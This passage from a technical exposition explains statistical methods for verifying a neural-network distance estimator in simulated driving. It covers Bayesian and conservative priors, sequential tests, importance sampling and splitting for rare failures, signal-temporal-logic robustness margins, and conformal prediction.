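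The two results still mean different things. Suppose she tests 1,000 networks, of which 990 have p = 0.989 and ten have p = 0.999. About six of the bad networks and six of the good ones complete 459 runs without a failure. Half of the networks that passed are therefore bad, even though the test passed fewer than 1% of the bad networks, as the frequentist limit requires. A Bayesian who knew the mix would give a passing network only a 50% chance of being good. The uniform prior gives 99% because it assumes a different mix, in which many networks have p far below 0.99 and would soon fail.

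### The same data with three priors

The table compares the uniform prior with a favourable prior, Beta(200, 1), and a sceptical one, Beta(98, 2). Relative to the uniform prior, the favourable prior adds 199 imaginary passes, and the sceptical prior adds 97 imaginary passes and one imaginary failure.

| Prior | Probability that p ≥ 0.99 before testing | After 300 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 99% |
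|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 95.1% | 458 |
| Favourable | 87% | 99.3% | 259 |
| Doubtful | 26% | 90.9% | 563 |

The uniform prior is far more pessimistic than the doubtful one but leads to a more optimistic posterior. Most of its weight below 0.99 is on values such as 0.5, which a few dozen clean runs rule out. The doubtful prior concentrates on values around 0.98, which are much harder to distinguish from 0.99.

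The choice of prior matters less with more data. After 6,100 runs with 43 failures, all three priors give a posterior probability between about 99% and 99.5%.

### Two sequential algorithms

Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, describe two sequential Bayesian algorithms.

One is the Bayes factor test, which Jha, Clarke and colleagues had introduced in 2009. The Bayes factor B is the probability of the results if p is above θ, divided by their probability if p is below θ, with each averaged over the prior on its side. The test accepts the component when B exceeds a threshold T, rejects it when B falls below 1/T, and otherwise simulates another run. For a beta prior,

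B = (π₁/π₀) × (1/F(θ) − 1)

where π₀ and π₁ are the prior probabilities that p is above and below θ, and F(θ) is the posterior probability that it is below. The test needs no indifference region.

Zuliani and colleagues prove that the probability of either kind of error is at most 1/T, but this is an average over the prior. With a uniform prior, θ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the test accepts after 239 runs without a failure. A component with p just below 0.99 passes all 239 about 9% of the time, well above the 0.1% bound on the average. The average is low because, under a uniform prior, most bad components have p far below 0.99 and fail early.

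A Bayes factor of 1,000 gives a posterior probability of 99.9% only if the engineer considered both hypotheses equally likely beforehand. The uniform prior gives odds of 1 to 99 that p is above 0.99. This Bayes factor raises those odds to about 10 to 1, a posterior probability of 91%.

The other algorithm, Bayesian interval estimation, produces an interval of fixed width 2δ. After each run, it centres the interval on the posterior mean, (s + a)/(n + a + b), and shifts it if it would extend beyond 0 or 1. It stops once the posterior probability that p lies in the interval exceeds a chosen value c. For the distance estimator with a uniform prior, δ = 0.005 and c = 0.99, a clean series ends after 458 runs, and the interval is then 0.99 to 1.

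### The fuel-control case study

Zuliani and colleagues tried both algorithms on a simulated petrol engine with three sensors that fail at random and recover after a second. The controller compensates for one faulty sensor but shuts the engine down if two or more are faulty. The requirement was that the fuel flow never stay at zero for a full second within 100 seconds. The table shows results with a uniform prior, T = 1,000 for the Bayes factor test, and δ = 0.01 and c = 0.99 for the interval.

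| Average seconds between faults, by sensor | Estimated p | Bayes factor test of p > 0.99 | Runs for interval estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.356 | Rejected after 2 runs | 15,205 |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0.853 | Rejected after 8 | 8,331 |
| 20, 10, 20 | 0.984 | Rejected after 1,626 | 1,121 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.996 | Accepted after 239 | 227 |

They calculated that the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound requires 23,026 runs for the same interval, about a hundred times as many as in the last row. (They used the one-sided formula; the two-sided one gives 26,492.) All 227 runs in that row passed, giving an interval of 0.98 to 1. A frequentist test that allows no failures needs 228 runs to show p ≥ 0.98 with 99% confidence, so the saving comes from replacing the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound rather than from Bayesian reasoning. At p = 0.5, Bayesian interval estimation took 16,582 runs on average, and a fixed-size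 Clopper–Pearson test needs about 16,700.

Informative priors, concentrated around the true probability, reduced the number of runs further. In the second row's setting, testing against a threshold of 0.9 took 255 runs instead of 710. However, Zuliani and colleagues obtained these priors by running their interval estimation on the same model, and the 255 runs don't include those used for that estimation.

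Kim and Kim's *Hybrid Statistical Model Checking Technique for Reliable Safety Critical Systems* uses Wald's test at low thresholds, such as 0.5 and 0.75, to reject poor systems quickly, and applies interval estimation only to the rest. The combination was up to 20% faster than interval estimation alone.

### Defending a prior for a learned component

Zuliani and colleagues consider a uniform prior adequate in practice, since simulation takes little compute and enough data will outweigh any prior that does not rule out the truth. *SReach* (Wang, Zuliani and colleagues, 2014), which presents a verification tool of the same name, also uses one in its experiments. A uniform prior is reasonable for thousands of runs but, as the comparison of the three priors showed, harder to defend for a few hundred clean ones.

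An earlier version of the network can supply a better prior. If it failed 12 of 2,000 runs, adding those counts in full would assume that retraining changed nothing. The engineer could instead count each old run as a tenth of a new one, which adds 198.8 passes and 1.2 failures to the uniform prior. The choice of a tenth is a judgement, but she can check it against the results of earlier retrainings. If they often doubled or halved the failure rate, the prior must give reasonable probability to changes of that size.

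Real tests can rule out very poor values of p. If the tests were independent, a component with p = 0.9 would pass 50 in a row only 0.5% of the time. Fifty passes do little to distinguish p = 0.98 from p = 0.99, though, and they measure performance on the road rather than in the simulator. The engineer must not use the same data for both the prior and the update.

The analyst can also be pessimistic by adding imaginary failures or by reporting the lowest posterior from several defensible priors. She should record the prior before the first run, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a prior that gives the answer they want.

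*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends formal elicitation of expert opinion, in which experts might say how surprised they would be by various patterns of failure. Nuclear risk assessors have used such methods where experimental evidence was lacking. The aim is to make the judgement transparent and repeatable, not to find an objectively correct prior.

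### Conservative Bayesian inference

An expert may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%" but not a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only such partial beliefs. It takes the lowest posterior probability given by any prior that agrees with them. Bishop, Bloomfield, Povyakalo and colleagues introduced the approach in 2011 for conventional safety-critical software.

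Suppose the engineer holds that 90% belief and then sees n clean runs. The worst prior puts 90% of its probability on a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, because that is the good value under which a clean record is least likely. It puts the other 10% just above 1%, because that is the bad value under which a clean record is most likely. The posterior probability that the estimator meets its requirement is then

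0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 99% after 265 clean runs. If she had been only 50% sure, she would need 508, or 751 if she had been 10% sure. A "conservative" analysis can therefore need fewer runs than a uniform prior, if she can justify the initial belief.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how many miles without a fatality would show that automated cars are as safe as human drivers. The human rate was 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles for 95% confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million miles with a 90% prior belief that the cars are a hundred times safer than humans, and 476 million with a 10% prior belief.

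The 90% belief needs strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but a distance estimator alone offers no such basis. After one fatality, the cars would also need 3.88 billion miles under this method to support a limit of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

An assessor needs to take the same care with her beliefs about a new version, because they affect how much more driving it needs. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) assume that the old version has already driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. It needs another 19 million miles if she is 99% sure, and another 170 million if she is 80% sure.

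A prior is conservative only for a particular claim and model. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for the claim that software will handle its next m uses without failure. This prior differs from the worst prior for a bound on the failure rate, and using the wrong one makes the result too optimistic.

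Missing detail can have the same effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026) analysed a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. After one failure, an analysis that ignored the type of failure could require a thousandth as many clean results to restore confidence as one that accounted for it. When they also allowed for doubt about whether the results were independent, the guaranteed confidence first rose with the number of clean results but eventually fell towards zero, because a very long clean record might only mean that conditions had stayed easy. This matters more for recorded drives than for situations that a computer draws independently.

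### Whether the stopping rule matters

Both of Zuliani and colleagues' algorithms check the evidence after every run, which would be a mistake with an ordinary confidence interval. Bayesians argue that s passes and f failures support the same conclusions about p whether the engineer planned the number of runs or stopped when she liked the result. Her decision to stop depends on p only through the results so far, so it cancels out of Bayes' theorem. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if one judges the evidence by the Bayes factor. If the components' values of p followed the prior, at most 1% of the components accepted at a 99% posterior probability of being good would be bad, under any stopping rule.

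Frequentists calculate error rates for a component with a fixed p. If the engineer uses a uniform prior and accepts as soon as the posterior probability that p meets the limit reaches 99%, a component just below the limit has more than a 1% chance of acceptance, because this rule amounts to extending a fixed-size test after every failure.

*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) argues that this matters for anyone who uses a default or convenient prior, because few people would base bets on one. The uniform prior, for example, makes p as likely to lie between 0.4 and 0.5 as between 0.9 and 1, which an engineer would hardly believe of a network she is about to submit for approval.

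*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) shows that rejecting a hypothesis once the Bayes factor against it reaches 1/α limits the probability of false rejection to α, even with optional stopping. If the hypothesis is a single value, such as p = 0.985, the limit is a full frequentist guarantee. If the hypothesis is a range, such as "p is below 0.99", the limit holds only on average over the prior within that range.

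An assessor should ask for a frequentist guarantee when the developer has an interest in passing and would choose the prior. Such a guarantee doesn't depend on a prior, and the extra runs it needs are usually feasible in simulation, even the 1,161 clean runs that a confidence sequence needs.

A Bayesian posterior is more useful when the decision concerns a particular component, tests are scarce or expensive, and there is documented evidence from before the test. The assessor should then agree on the prior beliefs in advance and ask for the worst posterior consistent with them. A frequentist bound from the same runs is also worth calculating. If the posterior probability reaches 99% but the frequentist bound falls well short of the requirement, the claim depends heavily on the prior, and the assessor should examine the evidence for that prior.

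## Estimating rare failures

If every run passes, it takes about 3/q runs to be 95% confident that the failure probability per run is at most q. If the engineer will tolerate one failure in a million runs, the distance estimator needs about 3 million runs without a failure. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because with ten-second runs it allows one failure in about every 2,800 hours of driving.

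Estimating q takes many more runs than bounding it. In n runs, the engineer expects nq failures, and the count typically varies by about √(nq). The 95% margin of error relative to q is therefore about 1.96/√(nq). For a margin of 10%, she has to see about 384 failures, which takes about 384/q runs.

| Failure probability per run | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Simulated driving in the clean runs | Runs to estimate the probability within 10% |
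|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 minutes | 38,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.5 days | 3.8 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 11 months | 384 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 950 years | 384 billion |

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a control policy for the Go2 robot that fails in about 0.036% of runs. Observing one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average. Observing a hundred takes about 280,000, and the estimated failure rate would still have a relative margin of error of 20%.

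### Why real-time testing falls short

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy on a test bench would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce one. One failure would also be far too few for a reliable estimate.

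*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate, software that has run for t hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing. Such an observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. An observer who needs even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must practically believe in those odds before the test.

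*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how long it would take to test self-driving cars on the road. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to complete the 275 million miles without a death that the classical calculation requires. If the cars' death rate equaled the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 500 years. Less serious outcomes require far less driving, and 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to match the rate of reported crashes. A larger fleet would also shorten the test. 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but this would put many cars on public roads before anyone had shown that they were safe.

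### What simulation changes

Testers can copy a simulation cheaply, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. Running in real time, 10,000 simulators finish 384 million ten-second runs in four and a half days.

However, the number of runs is the same as before, and the result applies only to the simulated distribution. Suppose one real drive in 10,000 contains something the simulator can't produce, such as an unusual reflection. The real failure rate could then be about one in 10,000, even if the engineer has precisely measured a simulated rate of one in a million.

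### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures common and then correcting for the change. The engineer draws situations from a proposal, a distribution R chosen to produce many failures, instead of the test distribution P. She then weights each failing run by P(x)/R(x), the likelihood ratio of its situation x, just as she reweighted the day and night runs. With Fᵢ equal to 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

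q̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ · P(xᵢ)/R(xᵢ)

The estimate is right on average, provided that R gives some probability to every situation in which the network can fail.

Suppose the sun is low behind the vehicle ahead in 0.1% of runs, and the distance estimator violates its contract in 2% of those runs and in no others. The violation probability q is then 0.001 × 0.02, or one in 50,000. Direct sampling needs 19.2 million runs to estimate q within 10%.

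The engineer instead simulates 40,000 runs, half of them with the sun low. About 400 of these 20,000 low-sun runs fail, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 400 × 0.002/40,000 = 0.00002, which is correct. Its margin is about 10%, and she has used 480 times fewer runs.

### A failure the proposal misses

Suppose the network also misjudges a particular kind of trailer in ordinary light, in 2 of every 100,000 ordinary runs. The true failure probability doubles to 0.00004. The engineer expects 0.4 such failures among the 20,000 ordinary runs in the test, so there is a 67% chance that she sees none. If she sees none, she reports 0.00002, half the true value, with a margin of 10%. The margin is small because every failure she saw had the same small weight.

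If one trailer failure occurs, its weight is 0.999/0.5, or about 2, a thousand times that of a low-sun failure. That single failure raises the estimate to 0.00007, nearly twice the truth. The method is still right on average, but she will run the test only once. If the proposal made the sun low in every run, the trailer failure would never occur, and more runs would only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

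The same thing happens with simpler systems. *Hypothesis testing for rare-event simulation* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and Scheinhardt, 2016) applied importance sampling to a model of a database with spare parts. The true failure probability was 0.0005, but after 30 weighted runs, one of the 95% intervals had an upper limit of 0.0000045, less than a hundredth of the true value.

A learned component makes such misses more likely, because its developers can't list in advance what will confuse it. Search methods can help build the proposal. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two such methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where direct sampling found none. But a proposal built this way favours the failures that the search found. The engineer should also choose the final proposal before starting the runs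 used for the estimate, so that the weighted results remain independent.

A common safeguard is to mix the test distribution P into the proposal R. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a share α of the runs from a distribution S that targets failures and the rest from P. Since R is at least (1 − α)P everywhere, no weight P/R exceeds 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the limit is 2, and the variance of the estimate is at most about twice that of direct sampling, even if S is useless.

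The mixing should happen once per run. If the engineer mixes at every time step instead, the run's weight is the product of its step weights. With α = 0.1 at each of 200 steps, the upper bound on that product is 0.9⁻²⁰⁰, which is more than a billion.

### Crash rates in hostile traffic

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used importance sampling to estimate the crash rate of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, as it drove laps of a simulated test town with intersections and roundabouts. According to the earlier *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the method selects the vehicle in the most critical position and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, while the other vehicles drive normally.

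About 3,500 laps took 936 hours on several cloud servers. The estimated crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate of 0.000003. To check the traffic model, Liu and colleagues also measured the crash rate of the simulated human drivers, which was within 3% of the real one.

The system received the true positions of other vehicles instead of camera images, so the estimate leaves out errors like those of the distance estimator. The system was also an easy case for the method because it crashed once every 330 miles, often enough to estimate the rate without importance sampling. For a car as safe as a human driver, direct sampling would need about 128 million simulated miles to estimate the crash rate to within 10%.

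### Splitting a run into levels

Importance splitting keeps the original distribution and restarts the runs that come closest to failure. Suppose the engineer simulates 1,000 runs and keeps the 100 with the largest errors in estimated distance. She restarts these from the moment they reached that level of error until she has 1,000 new runs, then keeps the worst 100 again and repeats the process. If a tenth of the runs in the sixth round exceed the contract's limit of 2 metres, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

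In general, if L₁ to L₆ are the levels and L₆ is failure,

q = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(L₆ | L₅)

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest number of runs. The example uses 6,000 runs. If they were independent, the standard error would be about 23%. Direct sampling would need 18.5 million runs for the same precision.

A restarted run needs new randomness, or it will end exactly like the original. If other drivers act at random, the engineer can save the simulator's state and continue from there with new random draws. If all the randomness is in the starting situation, she can use subset simulation, which makes small random changes to that situation and keeps only those that still reach the level.

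Both forms need a score that rises as a run approaches failure. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software often has no such score, because it fails under specific combinations of events rather than under too much of an identifiable stress. Neural networks have the same problem. Fog may gradually raise the distance estimator's error from half a metre to 2 metres, while an advertisement on the back of a van may make it jump straight to 10. Restarting the foggiest runs leads to more fog and never to the van, so the estimate includes only failures caused by fog. Liu and colleagues found a similar case in Autoware, which froze in a roundabout only when another car was in one specific position relative to it.

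Even with a good score, the restarted runs can all stay near one kind of failure. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes how this makes the estimate inaccurate and proposes keeping runs that head in several directions at each level.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced the handmade score with a learned one. They trained a network to place failures and normal cases in different regions of an abstract space, and scored each new case by how close it was to the failures. They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits, taking the estimate from a very large direct sample as the true failure rate. The mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of ordinary subset simulation with tuned settings, which consistently overestimated the failure rate. They calculate that, for a probability of one in 100,000,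 subset simulation needs about 100,000 samples, while direct sampling needs 10 million for a 10% standard error.

This improvement may not carry over to the distance estimator. Wang and colleagues needed labelled failures to build the score, and they chose among candidate scores by comparing them with direct sampling. That comparison is impractical when failures are rare. Their theorem limits how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, but a safety claim needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below it.

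### Checking a weighted estimate

The average weight over all runs, including those that pass, should be close to 1. If it clearly differs from 1, the code usually has a mistake. But this check can miss a proposal that leaves out some situations, because leaving out 0.1% of them still gives an average weight of 0.999.

The engineer should also check whether a few runs dominate the result. The effective number of failures is (Σw)²/Σw², where w stands for the weights of the failing runs. It is 400 in the low-sun example, but adding a single trailer failure lowers it to about 2. For splitting, she can count how many of the original 1,000 runs have descendants among the failures. If only three do, the estimate describes little more than those three situations.

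In the 67% of tests in which no trailer failure occurs, the average weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 400, so both of the simple checks look perfect. A stronger check is to repeat the whole procedure on an easier problem, such as estimating how often errors exceed 1 metre instead of 2, and compare the result with a direct-sampling estimate if these errors are common enough. Repeating the original estimate with a very different proposal distribution can also expose a failure that the first one missed.

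### Guarantees that survive weighting

The Clopper–Pearson interval does not apply to weighted results, because they can take values other than 0 and 1. Reijsbergen and colleagues found that Wald's sequential test and the Darling–Robbins test fail for the same reason. The Azuma test and Hoeffding's generalization of Okamoto's bound remain valid if the weights have a known upper limit.

Confidence intervals based on the normal distribution are reliable only with enough runs, and nobody knows in advance how many that is. In the database model, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 43% of the time after 10 weighted runs, 89% after 100 and about 95% after 1,000. Hoeffding's intervals contained it every time but were several times wider. They were usable only because the known failure and repair rates made it possible to prove that no failing run could have a weight above 0.0115.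 There is no comparable proof for a neural network, because it might fail in any situation, including those with the largest weights.

Dietrich and colleagues use an empirical Bernstein bound, which takes advantage of a low observed variance V. With confidence 1 − δ and a maximum weight M,

q ≤ q̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7M ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The method was tested on a simulated drone with a conventional controller and a true failure rate of about 1.37%. From a million runs, it gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for direct sampling with a binomial bound.

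The bound is much less useful when failures are rare. For the 40,000 low-sun runs at 99% confidence, it is 0.00064, 32 times the estimate. Almost all of the bound comes from its last term, which allows for unseen failures with a weight of 2. If 40,000 direct runs produced one failure, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be only 0.00017.

A better inequality could reduce this burden but not remove it. A proposal that makes some situations more likely must make others less likely, so some set of situations with total probability q is no more common in the weighted test than in a direct one. If the network fails in exactly those situations, the engineer needs about 3/q runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Importance sampling therefore greatly reduces the number of runs only if she knows where the failures are. For a limit of one in a million, she may be able to do without that knowledge,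 since 1,000 simulators running in real time finish 3 million direct runs in just over eight hours.

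## Measuring the margin by which a run passes or fails

A pass-or-fail monitor gives the same verdict on a run whose largest error is 1.99 metres as on a run with no error. A robustness value distinguishes the two because its size is the margin by which a run passes or fails. The value is positive if the run passes and negative if it fails.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, builds formulas from inequalities between measured quantities. It joins them with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators that have time limits, such as "always" and "eventually". The distance estimator's contract is already a formula of this kind. The robustness value ρ of a formula follows from the values of its parts:

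- The inequality f ≥ c has the value f − c, and f ≤ c has the value c − f.
- "Not φ" has the value −ρ(φ).
- "φ and ψ" has the lower of the two values, and "φ or ψ" has the higher.
- "Always φ" has the lowest value that φ takes in the time window, and "eventually φ" has the highest.

An implication φ ⇒ ψ means "not φ, or ψ", so its value is the higher of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ). Other definitions exist, but according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), testers and monitoring tools still use this one most often.

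The table applies the rules to five frames in which a vehicle comes into range. Visibility is 300 metres throughout, and all values are in metres.

| Frame | True distance | Estimate | Assumption | Guarantee | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 64.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 60 | 61.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 59 | 60.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 58 | 59.7 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 57 | 57.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

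The assumption's value is the lowest of d − 5, 60 − d and v − 100, and the guarantee's value is 2 − |e − d|. In frame 1, the estimate is 3.5 metres off, but the vehicle is 1 metre out of range, so the implication's value is 1. "Always" takes the lowest value in the last column, so the run passes by 0.3 metres.

A run with a margin of exactly 0 may pass or fail. For example, *SENTIL* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring running systems, gives "less than" and "at most" the same margin, although only "at most" holds when the two sides are equal.

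### What the margin adds

The margin shows near misses. The run in the table would still have passed if every estimate had been another 0.2 metres off, but not another 0.4 metres. If two networks both pass 459 runs, one with margins above 1 metre and the other with several margins below 0.1 metres, the engineer has a reason to prefer the first.

The margin also helps guide a search for failures, because the search can move from a situation that passes by 0.8 metres to one that passes by 0.3 metres. Pass-or-fail results score all passing situations the same, so they can't guide the search until it finds its first failure. Importance splitting also needs a graded score like the margin.

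Finally, the engineer gets a number from every run instead of one bit, so she can bound the whole distribution of margins.

### What a minimum can hide

The contract's margins are all in metres, but a metre of visibility and a metre of estimation error are not comparable. Suppose a vehicle is 30 metres ahead, visibility is 100.5 metres and the estimate is 10 metres too long. The guarantee's value is −8, but the assumption's value is only 0.5, so the implication's value is −0.5. The serious error looks like a near miss because slightly thicker fog would have made the assumption false, and the contract would then have held despite the error.

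Thick fog causes a worse distortion. If visibility is 20 metres throughout a run, the run passes by at least 80 metres whatever the network does. If 5% of runs take place in such fog and pass by 80 metres, and the rest fail by 2 metres, the mean margin is +2.1 metres although the satisfaction probability is 5%.

The engineer can avoid both problems by excluding vacuous runs and scoring only the guarantee, over the frames where the assumption holds. A run's margin is then 2 metres minus its largest error in those frames. The rest of this section uses this score, so all probabilities in it are conditional on the contract applying.

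Taking the minimum of the margins can also let one requirement mask another. Suppose the contract also requires each estimate to arrive within 0.05 seconds of the picture. The margin of that requirement can't exceed 0.05, so the combined margin can't either. If the estimates arrive instantly, the combined margin is 0.05 whether the largest distance error is 0.1 metres or 1.9, so a search that relies on it can't detect that the network is close to failing.

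Dividing each margin by its tolerance puts both requirements on a scale where 1 is perfect. This doesn't change which runs pass, but it does change every mean and most comparisons between runs, so the engineer should fix the scale beforehand. The minimum still shows only the worse of the two margins, so it is safer to record them separately as well. Similarly, the score for "always" reflects only the worst frame, so a run with one frame half a metre over the limit scores the same as a run with 200 such frames.

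### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose a network passes 80% of runs by 1.5 metres and fails the other 20% by 1 metre. Its mean margin is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1 metre. A second network that passes every run by 0.5 metres has a lower mean margin, 0.5 metres, even though it fails no runs.

A positive mean margin puts a lower bound on the satisfaction probability p. No margin can exceed 2 metres, and failing runs have negative margins, so the mean is at most 2p metres. A mean of 1 metre therefore guarantees only that p is at least 50%. To guarantee that p is at least 99%, the mean would have to be at least 1.98 metres, which means that the largest error in a run would average at most 2 centimetres.

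Bounding the mean is also difficult. If the network's output has no limit, an error can be arbitrarily large, and no method can give a valid lower bound on the mean from samples alone. No matter how many runs the engineer completes, a failure too rare to appear in them could be large enough to make the mean negative.

Budde and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a model in which the mean comes from an outcome with a probability of about one in a thousand. They took 500 samples at a time and calculated the textbook 95% interval, which contained the true mean only about 39% of the time. This matches the chance of seeing the rare outcome at least once, 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰.

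### Bounding the whole distribution

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the distribution itself. Let F(x) be the probability that a run's margin is at most x, and let F̂(x) be the fraction of n independent runs with such a margin. Then

P(|F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε for some x) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, ε is 0.043. Okamoto's bound gives the same ε for a single threshold, but here it applies to every threshold at once. The engineer can therefore look at the results before choosing a threshold, such as half a metre, and estimating how often the margin falls below it.

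Suppose 0.5% of her 1,000 runs fail and 20% have margins below 1 metre. With 95% confidence, the true figures are at most 4.8% and 24.3%. The first bound is weak, since the Clopper–Pearson interval would put the failure rate at no more than about 1.2%. Showing p ≥ 99% with 99% confidence takes 26,492 runs using the inequality, even if none fail, compared with 459 using the failure-free test.

The inequality also bounds the mean if the margins have a known lower limit. To get the lower bound, the engineer replaces the best 4.3% of her results with the worst possible margin and averages again. Budde and colleagues prove that the resulting interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. The bound can still be useless if the worst possible margin is very low. If the network's output is between 0 and 200 metres, the worst possible margin is −193 metres, for a vehicle 5 metres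 away. Even if all 1,000 runs passed by 1.5 metres, the lower bound on the mean would be about −6.9 metres.

Quantiles depend much less on extreme values than means do. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, derive bounds on quantiles and tail averages from the same inequality. All the bounds hold simultaneously, so the permitted error need not be divided among them. They added these bounds to MODES and tried them on a coupon-drawing model with 17 billion states. After 1,000 runs, they had a lower bound of 11.82 on the mean number of draws, but no upper bound. The bounds were 10 and 11 for the 30% quantile, and 7.28 and 9.21 for the average over the lowest 30% of outcomes. With only 100 runs, the quantile was already bounded between 9 and 11, but the bounds on the tail average were much wider, at 4.56 and 10.14.

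### The lowest margin in 459 runs

If the engineer needs only one quantile, she can read a bound directly from the sorted margins. After 459 runs, she can be 99% confident that at least 99% of all runs have a margin no smaller than the lowest she saw. This bound comes from Wilks' formula, which nuclear engineers apply to the highest result instead.

This test needs the same number of runs as the failure-free test, but its result is more informative. If the lowest margin is 0.3 metres, at least 99% of runs pass by 0.3 metres or more. If it is −0.4 metres, the estimator has failed the pass-or-fail test, but the engineer still knows that the largest error is at most 2.4 metres in at least 99% of runs. To depend less on one odd run, she can plan 662 runs and use the second-lowest margin, or 838 and use the third-lowest.

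Conformal prediction uses the same sorted list to predict the next run's margin. If the engineer completes 99 runs and then one more, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the lowest margin. The new run therefore has at least a 99% chance of matching or beating the lowest margin among the first 99.

This takes 99 runs instead of 459 because the guarantee is weaker. Its 99% is an average over both the 99 calibration runs and the new one. There is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the engineer draws 99 runs for which fewer than 99% of future runs will do at least as well as the worst of them. The 459-run guarantee instead gives 99% confidence, over the draw of the 459 runs, in a claim about 99% of future runs. Both methods average over situations, so neither shows that 99% of night runs do well.

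A variant called training-conditional conformal prediction also separates the two probabilities, and for the lowest margin it gives the 459-run formula. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, warn against applying it to pass-or-fail results. After too many failures, the method predicts "pass or fail", which is always right and contains no information but still counts towards the method's success rate. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how confidently a particular set of results shows that p is high.

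Coppola and Mazo find this confusion in three 2024 papers on the safety of robots and learned controllers, by Lin and Bansal, by Chilakamarri and colleagues, and by Vincent and colleagues. The mistake is in the justification. The numbers may still be right, because the same binomial sum gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which has its own proof.

### Predicting margins with a surrogate model

Conformal prediction is more useful when the margin depends on known conditions. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, train a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the margin from a simulation's parameters, such as the starting speed. In most of their case studies, they simulated 100 runs for each region of the parameter space. They fitted the surrogate to half of the runs and recorded its errors on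 the other half.

For a 95% guarantee, they take the 49th smallest of the 50 errors as the distance d. A new run's margin then lies within d of the surrogate's prediction with at least 95% probability. To judge a whole region, they find the lowest and highest predictions in it and widen that range by d on both sides. If the widened range lies entirely above zero, they label the region safe, and if it lies entirely below zero, unsafe. Otherwise they split the region and repeat.

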